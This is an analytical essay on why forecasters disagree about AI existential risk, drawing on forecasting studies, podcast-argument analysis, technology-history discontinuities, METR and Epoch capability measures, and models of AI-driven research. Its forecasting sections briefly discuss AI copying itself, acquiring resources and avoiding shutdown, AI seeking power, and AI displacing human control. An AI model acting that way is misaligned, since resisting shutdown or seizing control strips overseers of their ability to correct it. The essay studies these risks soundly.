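The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about both the pace of AI progress and how dangerous fast progress would be. The concerned group's median probability that AI would write and deploy new AI software on its own by 2030 was 10%, and the sceptics' was 2%. If that happened, the concerned group would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 30% and the sceptics at 0.21%, a more than hundredfold difference.

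The two groups disagreed most sharply about pace when asked whether economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group thought this 43% likely and the sceptics 2%. If it happened, the concerned group would put the risk at 26% and the sceptics at 0.5%. This is a less clean test, because rapid growth could be good news. One concerned participant reasoned that if humanity had survived a year of such growth, it had probably built AI far beyond human ability without being destroyed by it.

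The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with one participant from each side, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, starts at 0.20% and would move to 0.22% after a yes or 0.196% after a no. Yael starts at 22.9% and would move to 30.5% or 19.4%. A yes would widen the gap between them from about 23 percentage points to 30, while a no would narrow it to 19. Because both think a no is more likely, they can expect the gap to shrink on average by a little over one point, or about 5%.

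That 5% measures how much one question is likely to settle the disagreement by 2030, not how much of the disagreement comes from pace. It is small partly because someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. Nobody asked the participants what they would think if several surprising things happened together, as they probably would in a fast takeoff.

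Some familiar measures of progress had little effect on either group's estimates of the risk. Learning that American economic growth had averaged 4% or more from 2023 to 2030 would not change the median member's estimate in either group. The sceptics were more likely than the concerned group to expect AI to solve novel maths problems by 2030 (20% against 10%), which suggests that people can expect quite a lot from AI and still think it poses little risk.

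Questions about control mattered a great deal to the concerned group. If experts they chose agreed by 2030 that someone had found an alignment solution that should work in principle, the group's median risk estimate would drop from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' would not change. The sceptics cared more about whether anyone would develop technologies able to kill everyone, and whether AI had been caught seeking power.

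Each group would also learn most from hearing that people like themselves had changed their minds. For the sceptics, that meant the median superforecaster putting the probability of extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it meant at least three of five named alignment researchers halving their estimates. Their answers are consistent with either sensible deference to people whose judgement they trust or loyalty to a group.

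These results come from 22 people whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so they are weak evidence about people with moderate views. Participants spent about ten minutes on most of the questions, and the sample is too small to rank many of the cruxes reliably. People on each side may also have pictured different events. A worried person told that an AI had resisted being switched off might imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine a laboratory demonstration that barely met the definition.

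### This century and the next thousand years

Sceptics who think AI will never be dangerous have little reason to prepare for it, while those who think it will become dangerous in a few centuries may want to prepare, but not yet. The participants' longer-run forecasts suggest that many of the sceptics are in the second group.

The organisers asked about a range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including AI causing extinction, misaligned AI halving the population, and AI pushing human well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of these outcomes at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the whole period. One sceptic said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

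This comparison covers more outcomes as well as a longer period, so the longer period may not fully explain the agreement. But counting more kinds of disaster probably wouldn't have produced agreement by itself, since the groups were still far apart, at 1% and 32%, on whether AI would kill most of humanity this century.

Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The concerned group's median estimate was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

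The sceptics' forecasts give some support to Cotra's idea that less worried people expect a very slow takeoff. The sceptics expect powerful AI this century, but they expect it to become dominant only about 350 years after the century ends. Some of them pointed to a "long tail" of tasks that would still need people, and to the physical abilities that AI would need before it could do severe harm. However, the forecasts don't fully separate a slow takeoff from successful control. A sceptic might give a late date because they expect AI to take centuries to become that capable, or because they expect people to keep very capable AI in a subordinate role.

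Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups differ over how soon AI will be far more capable than people, how often it will develop goals that threaten them, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Only the first is purely a question of pace, though how well society responds depends partly on how much time it has.

Underneath these differences, the groups started from different precedents. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. One commenter argued that relying on such arguments is unavoidable, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future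 are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. I think both are right, so the sceptics' demand for demonstrations is reasonable, but it could leave them convinced only when it is too late to prepare early.

### Arguments from a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied public statements instead of recruiting participants. They used language models to analyse nearly 500 long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two models independently broke each guest's case into conclusions and premises, and a third compared their work and made the final choice.

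The models sorted the premises into claims about present or past facts, forecasts, causal claims, value judgements and definitions. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and compared the argument for each optimistic conclusion with the argument for each pessimistic conclusion by a different speaker. In 82% of the pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other. The models then looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other disagreements.

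People who talk mostly about facts have more chances to disagree about facts. Koçak and colleagues therefore compared each type's share of root disagreements with its base rate, which is its share of all the premises in the paired arguments.

| Type of claim | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Existential risk: base rate | Jobs: share of root disagreements | Jobs: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
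| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

On both topics, forecasts cause more than twice as many root disagreements as their share of the premises would suggest, while facts and values cause fewer than expected. But when guests discuss AI companions and human relationships, forecasts cause about as many root disagreements as expected, and the guests often argue about what a good relationship is.

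The forecast figures cover all claims about what will happen, including some that aren't about pace, such as the prediction that everyone will have an AI assistant clever enough to block manipulation by other AIs. Some causal claims do depend on pace, such as the claim that gradual development lets engineers add safeguards at each step. The share of disagreement that is about pace could therefore be higher or lower than 25.7%.

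The arguments that guests use most often are partly about the pace of AI progress and partly about what goals or drives AI would have. On pace, 11 pessimistic arguments involve technology advancing faster than human oversight, and ten optimistic ones involve the claim that nobody has a credible near-term path to superintelligence. On goals and drives, 14 pessimistic arguments involve a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no room for humans, and six optimistic ones involve the claim that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, because people design it and it did not evolve.

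### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The comparison between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, illustrates the method. LeCun argues that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. He says superintelligence will arrive through a series of slightly smarter systems, so engineers can build one as smart as a cat, add guardrails, and work upwards. He compares this to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it for decades. He also argues that people can use good AIs against any that go rogue, and that new technologies have always produced countermeasures.

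Yampolskiy argues that nobody can control superintelligence permanently. He compares the task to writing the most complex software ever made without bugs and keeping it that way for a century or more, with no second chance after an existential disaster. He also argues that formal verification, or mathematically proving that a program behaves as intended, never gives complete certainty and is especially unreliable for a system that can modify itself and store parts of its code elsewhere.

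The models found seven disagreements between them and classified three as roots:

- whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast);
- whether good AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable (a causal claim);
- whether the history of countermeasures applies to disasters that allow no second chance (a question of fact).

The other four disagreements are about iterative guardrails, building in obedience, whether better AI is safer AI, and which analogy fits. According to the models, all four follow from the disagreement over whether progress will be gradual, and would disappear if LeCun and Yampolskiy resolved it.

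I doubt that agreeing on the pace of AI progress would settle Yampolskiy and LeCun's disagreement about control. The models contrast LeCun's gradualism with Yampolskiy's premise that AI systems will keep improving, eventually modify themselves, and meet malicious people. That premise doesn't require sudden progress. Even if Yampolskiy agreed that superintelligence would take 50 years of small steps, he could still say that verification never reaches certainty and that one failure would be final. LeCun could accept a faster timeline and still think that AI has no urge to dominate anyone. The pace only affects how much time they have to find out who is right.

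Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. Their review is reassuring about the extraction, but it doesn't settle which disagreements are roots, because deciding that is a later and harder step. The models also supplied unstated premises for about three-quarters of the conclusions, and many of the paired speakers never debated each other, so nobody knows which disagreements would have remained if the speakers had talked.

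The low figure for values should also be treated with some caution, because one podcast host's guests may agree on values more than the public does. Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent evidence that moral conflict is not the main cause, but values were not one of the four explanations that Rosenberg and colleagues set out to test.

### Philosophies of technological change

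Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, ask why people disagree about how fast AI will progress. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that it will. They trace the split to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology, and whether innovation will grow exponentially, grow steadily or stall.

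The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about the third question. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off in an S-curve, but thinks that new technologies keep replacing old ones, so overall progress continues exponentially. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Modis thinks that overall progress will follow an S-curve too, because anything that grows under competition meets limits. Since the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, the same data can support both views for a long time.

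People have made wrong forecasts with both kinds of curve. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected use to level off at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet.

Fisher and Severini conclude that scientific proof can't settle any of the three questions, and that technical experts therefore have less authority over the future of AI than politicians assume. This seems right for the whole course of history but too strong for the next few years. An official deciding whether to prepare now doesn't need to know whether progress will level off in 2090, and measurements can show whether it is levelling off before 2030. Fisher and Severini also base their conclusions on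 a reading of prominent authors, which shows which assumptions those authors rely on but not how common each assumption is.

Their explanation is consistent with the idea that people disagree about pace, since two of the three questions are about predicting technology and the shape of its growth. It also fits the adversarial collaboration, where sceptics started by assuming that the world changes slowly. If they are right, a new test score may do little to reduce the disagreement, because each side will interpret it to match the growth it already expects.

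### How much of the disagreement is about pace

It is tempting to look for a single percentage, but there may not be one. Suppose the risk of catastrophe this century is the chance that AI far beyond human ability arrives in time, multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. These made-up figures match the two groups' final medians:

| | Chance such AI arrives by 2100 | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Risk |
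|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 1.2% | 0.12% |

If the concerned person adopted the sceptic's timeline, her estimate would fall from 20% to 2.5%, which would close almost nine-tenths of the gap. If she instead kept her timeline and adopted his confidence about control, her estimate would fall to about 1%. Either pace or control can therefore seem to explain nearly all of the gap, because the risk depends on both.

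If the sceptic adopted her timeline, by contrast, his estimate would rise only from 0.12% to about 1%. Evidence of slow progress could therefore greatly reassure worried people, while evidence of fast progress would worry most sceptics only a little more, unless it also showed that AI was hard to control. Similarly, most of the expected convergence on the METR crux came from the concerned group becoming less worried if the dangerous abilities failed to appear.

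Expectations about pace could explain the whole gap only if the sceptics saw about a half a per cent chance of AI far beyond human ability by 2100. That is hard to reconcile with the 90% chance they give to AI that outperforms people in nearly every economically relevant field. They would have to think that getting from there to far beyond human ability was almost certain to take until the next century. The gap also remains large in forecasts where both groups assume rapid progress. So pace is probably a large part of the disagreement, but beliefs about whether people can control AI and recover from its failures matter at least as much to the sceptics' low estimates.

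People can also disagree about the size of the risk and still agree that it is urgent. Several sceptics thought their own estimates were alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. The worked example in the previous section leads to the same conclusion when the harm is large enough.

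People can also agree that a change is coming but disagree about whether it is an emergency. In one of the podcast comparisons, Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Altman thinks the transition will make society richer and is no cause for concern, while Dalio wants governments to treat it as an emergency. They disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared, whether displaced workers will find new jobs without help, and how much society owes those workers if they don't.

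Extracted arguments also show only how people defend their views, which may differ from how they came to hold them. According to Fisher and Severini, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent scientists to warn about AI, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and described himself as "mildly depressed". Surveying a large group of people about their AI timelines, their trust that AI can be controlled and the policies they support would show how often these beliefs go together outside a small circle of forecasters and podcast guests. Surveying the same people again after a few years would be even more informative, because it would show whether those who had changed their minds about pace had also changed their minds about policy.

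## Steady and sudden progress in technology history and AI tests

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Historical records of measures such as ship speed and bridge length provide a partial test of that assumption, because they show how often a technology suddenly improved well beyond its past levels.

### Jumps in the history of technology

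The research group AI Impacts (2015) examined 38 technological trends. For each new record, it extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how many more years that trend would have taken to reach the record. Suppose the record speed for some journey has been rising by 1 mile per hour every five years, and a new vehicle beats it by 20 miles per hour. The jump equals about 100 years of earlier progress.

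*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) identifies ten events that produced jumps worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate and clearly departed from any plausible reading of the earlier trend. Five more produced clear jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 departed from a trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too sparse or noisy for these to be remarkable.

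Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic example of sudden progress. Over about a thousand years, people had improved explosives from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a jump of about 350 years, but for a different reason. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for eighty years, and Alcock and Brown's converted bomber crossed at about four times their record speed. Aeroplanes had been improving for 16 years by then, but this hadn't affected the transatlantic record because none could fly the 1,600 miles. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, so if it had been able to cross the ocean it would have been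 only about six years ahead of the ships. When an aeroplane could finally make the crossing, the record rose by all the later improvements in speed at once. Grace thinks that people watching rockets improve could have predicted a similar jump when intercontinental missiles arrived in 1957.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one clear jump of more than a century's progress. That figure is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that it thought might contain jumps, and it treats its results as a loose upper bound. Discover reported that the group offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. Even so, Grace came to think jumps were more common than she had believed, partly because the team found some where it wasn't looking for them. On average, each trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump in a given year, or about 1% per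 decade.

A jump may also be a sign that faster progress will follow. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as such a change. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987, a new material brought a jump equal to 140 years of progress at that rate, and the rate then rose to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, people who see a discontinuity in AI should also expect progress to accelerate.

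### Whether AI belongs in this comparison

Only two of the trends concern AI, and neither contains a jump of ten years or more. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the current AI boom, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

However, ten years is a poor threshold for jumps in AI. If a company released a model in 2027 that the trend implied for 2030, governments would lose three years of preparation, but the jump would be too small to count as even a moderate one. A century-sized jump is hardly imaginable in a measure that doubles every seven months, since it would take about 170 doublings at once. The lack of ten-year jumps in AI is therefore weak reassurance for an official planning the next five years.

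How often large jumps appear also depends on what is measured. AI Impacts found them in 11 of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, but in none of the six trends in a product's overall performance. Engineers can often improve one feature a lot by sacrificing others. Germany's Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous known record was around one mile, but it carried a small payload and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. An AI company might similarly train a model to excel at one test. Jumps on single tests should then be more common than jumps in general ability, though six trends in overall performance are too few to be confident of this.

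People who expect a jump in AI tend to compare it to nuclear weapons. Those weapons drew on newly discovered physics and a sharp rise in spending, and they needed a critical mass of material to work. Spending on AI has also risen sharply. The historical record can't show whether general intelligence has something like a critical mass, but if it does, ships and bridges are a poor guide to how AI will progress.

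### How the choice of measure creates or hides a jump

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, reduced the time needed to send a short message by more than 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have travelled faster by ship. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram, but there is no clear evidence of a jump in explosive power per dollar.

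The size of a jump also depends on the assumed trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

AI researchers had a similar dispute about language models in 2022 and 2023. Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, described "emergent abilities" that were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On three-digit addition, for example, scores stayed close to zero while the computing power used in training increased many times over, then rose sharply. This worried some people because a developer might train a slightly larger model and find it had a dangerous ability that earlier models had shown no sign of.

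Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. A model usually got credit for an addition problem only if every digit was right. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the same models improved smoothly. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by scoring them just as strictly.

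Suppose each new model is 2 percentage points more reliable than the last at each step, and a task succeeds only if every step does. A model that gets 90% of steps right has about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of completing a 50-step task.

| Success on each step | 10-step task | 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 28% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 92% | 43% | 1.5% |
| 94% | 54% | 4.5% |
| 96% | 66% | 13% |
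| 98% | 82% | 36% |

Someone who tests only the 50-step task sees four models that almost always fail and then two that start to succeed, even though performance on single steps improves steadily across all six.

Schaeffer and his colleagues' result helps explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly, but those abilities can still be dangerous. If the 50-step task is breaking into a bank's computers, the risk to the bank depends on how often an AI completes all 50 steps. Their work suggests that testers could get more warning by measuring success on individual steps as well as on the whole task, provided they know which steps matter.

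It is also unclear which column, if any, shows the "true" rate of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that none does. To say that AI is improving exponentially, or that a model was a big leap, we need a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, like degrees on a thermometer. Test scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but a small rise in score might reflect a huge gain in ability or a trivial one. This is a serious problem for claims about the shape of progress, but it matters less for questions such as when AI will be able to do a particular job, which require only a measure of how well AI does that job.

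### METR's time horizon

METR's answer to the problem is to measure difficulty in human working time. Its method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, starts with skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, who attempt most of the tasks while METR times them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, which one can write as

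chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents usually finish several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes on its original set of tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so someone who knows the project might do the same work in much less time.

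The approach makes models from very different periods comparable. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on the set of tasks it used for these estimates, because the set has too few hard tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. If a model solves nearly everything, the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50% depends on a few long tasks, and one faulty task can shift that estimate by many hours. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, with a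 horizon of 320 minutes, the uncertainty range was 170 to 729 minutes.

Adding harder tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR nevertheless published an expanded test in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The expanded test includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

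The speed of that growth depends on the period measured. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, but 89 days for models released since 2024. The choice of tasks explains part of the difference, since the older task set gave 109 days for the same recent period.

A later analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

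Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This could have exaggerated progress in 2024, when leading models were in the easier range. It can't explain the growth in the year after February 2025, because the horizon was already above that range. It rose from about one hour to about 12, doubling every three to four months.

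### From 12 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 14 times the 12-hour horizon of February 2026, or 3.8 doublings. How long that takes depends on which trend continues. The last column applies the same method to an 80% success rate instead of 50%. At that rate, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of four hours in early 2026, which is 5.4 doublings short of a working month.

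| Doubling time | Months from 12 hours, at 50% success | Date | Months from 4 hours, at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 | January 2027 | 16 |
| 4 months | 15 | May 2027 | 22 |
| 7 months | 27 | May 2028 | 38 |

The dates depend less on the starting point than on the doubling time. If METR's estimate of the horizon in February 2026 was 2.3 times the true value, the dates would be three and a half months later at the fastest rate and eight and a half months later at the slowest.

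There is also a reason to expect the slowest rate. *METR Time Horizons* suggests that the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. Companies could increase spending on this training very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it uses a sizeable share of their computing power, its use can't keep growing faster than their total computing power, so the post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027.

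Even so, only 16 months separate the dates when the fastest and slowest trends reach tasks that take a working month. That gap is too small to be the main reason some people's timelines differ by decades. They must disagree about whether any of these trends will continue, or about how much a month-long test task resembles a month of someone's job.

### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single test is of little use for a long comparison, because early models score almost nothing and later ones score almost full marks. Epoch gets round this by giving each model an ability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and assuming that

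expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Models that took both an old test and a new one link the two, so Epoch can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they never took the same test. The size of a point is arbitrary, and Epoch set it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

On this scale, the best model's score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and roughly 15 points a year afterward, which is about 90% faster. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year since GPT-5. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Anthropic's internal version rose 1.9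 times as fast after October 2025 as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). So the predicted slowdown had not appeared in the index by September 2026.

These figures fit METR's quite well. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. That implies a doubling every seven or eight months at 8 points a year, and every four months at 15 points a year. Some agreement is to be expected, since the rule comes from models that METR had tested, but it does mean that the speed-up isn't limited to METR's tasks.

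The speed-up may still be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, which draw mostly on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, so the fields are well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools, but it had too little earlier data to be sure. The change since 2024 is therefore best described as faster progress on easily checked work, and it is unknown whether progress on other work has sped up as much.

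### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

Progress on one test in 2026 looked much more like a jump. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March, puts an AI into small game-like environments without instructions, where it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments. The best AI score at release was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September.

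Astra's score depends heavily on its harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness and is the fair figure to compare with other models' scores. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. A better harness can evidently produce a sudden gain of 37 points without a new model being trained.

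ARC-AGI-3 was too new to have an earlier trend, so the rise cannot be called a discontinuity. The rise also looks steadier when scores are converted to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of success to failure, which is the scale on which progress is even in Epoch's formula. The scores become −5.3, −0.8 and +0.5, a gain of 4.5 in the first four months and 1.4 in the next six weeks, or about one unit a month throughout. Three readings are too few to establish a trend, but they are what one would expect from rapid, steady progress.

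Astra's score on Epoch's index supports the same reading, because it was close to the existing trend. If a new kind of general ability had appeared in 2026, the index would probably have jumped too. More likely, models had been getting better at exploring, remembering and planning, and needed a certain level of all three before they could score much on this test, much as aeroplanes had to improve gradually before they could cross the Atlantic.

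That reading shouldn't reassure anyone who planned to use the test as an alarm. If a government had decided in March to start a one-year programme once any model reached 10%, it would have been less than six months into the programme when a model scored above 60%.

### What the scores leave out

METR rates the "messiness" of its tasks on a 16-point scale, giving points for things that make real work awkward. In its 2025 study, the longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, according to Second Thoughts, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check for success, and agents don't have to deal with other people. METR has also found that agents do much worse when people judge all of their work than when a program checks it.

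METR's November 2026 update tested judgement more directly. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such work matters a great deal for the pace of AI progress, because AI research involves choosing what to investigate, and nobody can check that choice quickly.

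If AI improves as fast on messy work as it does on tests, its performance on messy work trails its test performance by a fixed delay. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that the task lengths implied by test scores are 33 and 41 times longer. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. But Naam argues that the gap is widening. If he is right, the dates from the extrapolation above could be many years too early for real work.

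High reliability is even harder to infer from these scores. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours. The type of curve METR uses then implies that the agent succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. Even that is a guess. METR says that measuring 99% reliability accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could badly distort the result. An employer who needs at least 99% reliability learns little from a 16-hour 50% horizon.

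## Models of AI speeding up AI research

The dates for month-long tasks are based on the assumption that AI keeps improving at a steady rate. If AI does more of the research that improves AI, that rate could rise, and AI could complete such tasks before even the earliest of those dates. Economists and forecasters have modeled this possibility. In most of their models, the outcome depends on whether better AI adds research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find.

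### The feedback loop and what resists it

Suppose an AI company sets aside 10,000 chips to run AI systems that do AI research. These systems find a way to do the same quality of work with half the computing power, so the company can run twice as many of them on the same chips, or the same number of more capable ones. They then look for the next improvement, and the cycle repeats. Because this cycle requires no new chips, people who expect an intelligence explosion often expect it to start in software.

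The cycle gets harder to sustain because researchers usually make the easy improvements first. A small team might take a few months to halve the cost of running a model, and a larger team might then need a year to halve it again. Most ideas also need testing. Someone who thinks of a better training method has to train a model with it to see if it works, and a thousand AI researchers sharing the same chips may spend much of their time waiting for a turn.

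Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves out the possibility that each improvement is harder to make than the last. If the difficulty rises fast enough, even a fully automated laboratory would make slower and slower progress.

### The standard model

Economists usually write the loop as

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

*S* is software efficiency. If *S* is 4, a given result takes a quarter of the computing power it took at the start. *R* is research effort, the amount of research that people and AI do in a month, and *k* is a constant that sets the starting speed.

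The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and effort stays the same, the growth rate halves every time *S* doubles.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *R* grows in proportion to *S*, and the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, usually written as *r* = λ/β > 1, and slows if λ is smaller.

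For example, suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If β = 0.8, each doubling takes 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as much research as the last. Twice as many AI researchers are doing that research, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and the second takes about 10.4 months. If β = 1.25, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research. With twice as many researchers, that takes 1.19 times as long, so the second doubling takes about 14.3 months.

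| | β = 0.8 (*r* = 1.25) | β = 1 (*r* = 1) | β = 1.25 (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 57 months |
| Total time for a thousandfold gain | 5.8 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

The accelerating and slowing cases end up far apart, but their second doublings differ by only four months, which would be hard to notice in noisy data. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also argues, using a different model, that a feedback loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate. Rapid progress can also happen without self-amplification. A company that triples its staff and chips every year may improve its software very quickly even if *r* is well below 1.

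### What the model leaves out

If the doubling times in the first column kept shrinking forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. Real software has limits, so λ and β can't stay constant indefinitely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of low-level code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency and so can improve only twofold.

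The loop can also stall if AI is good at only part of the research. Suppose two necessary processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham's team expects this unevenness to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until it is limited by the parts of the research that AI can't yet improve.

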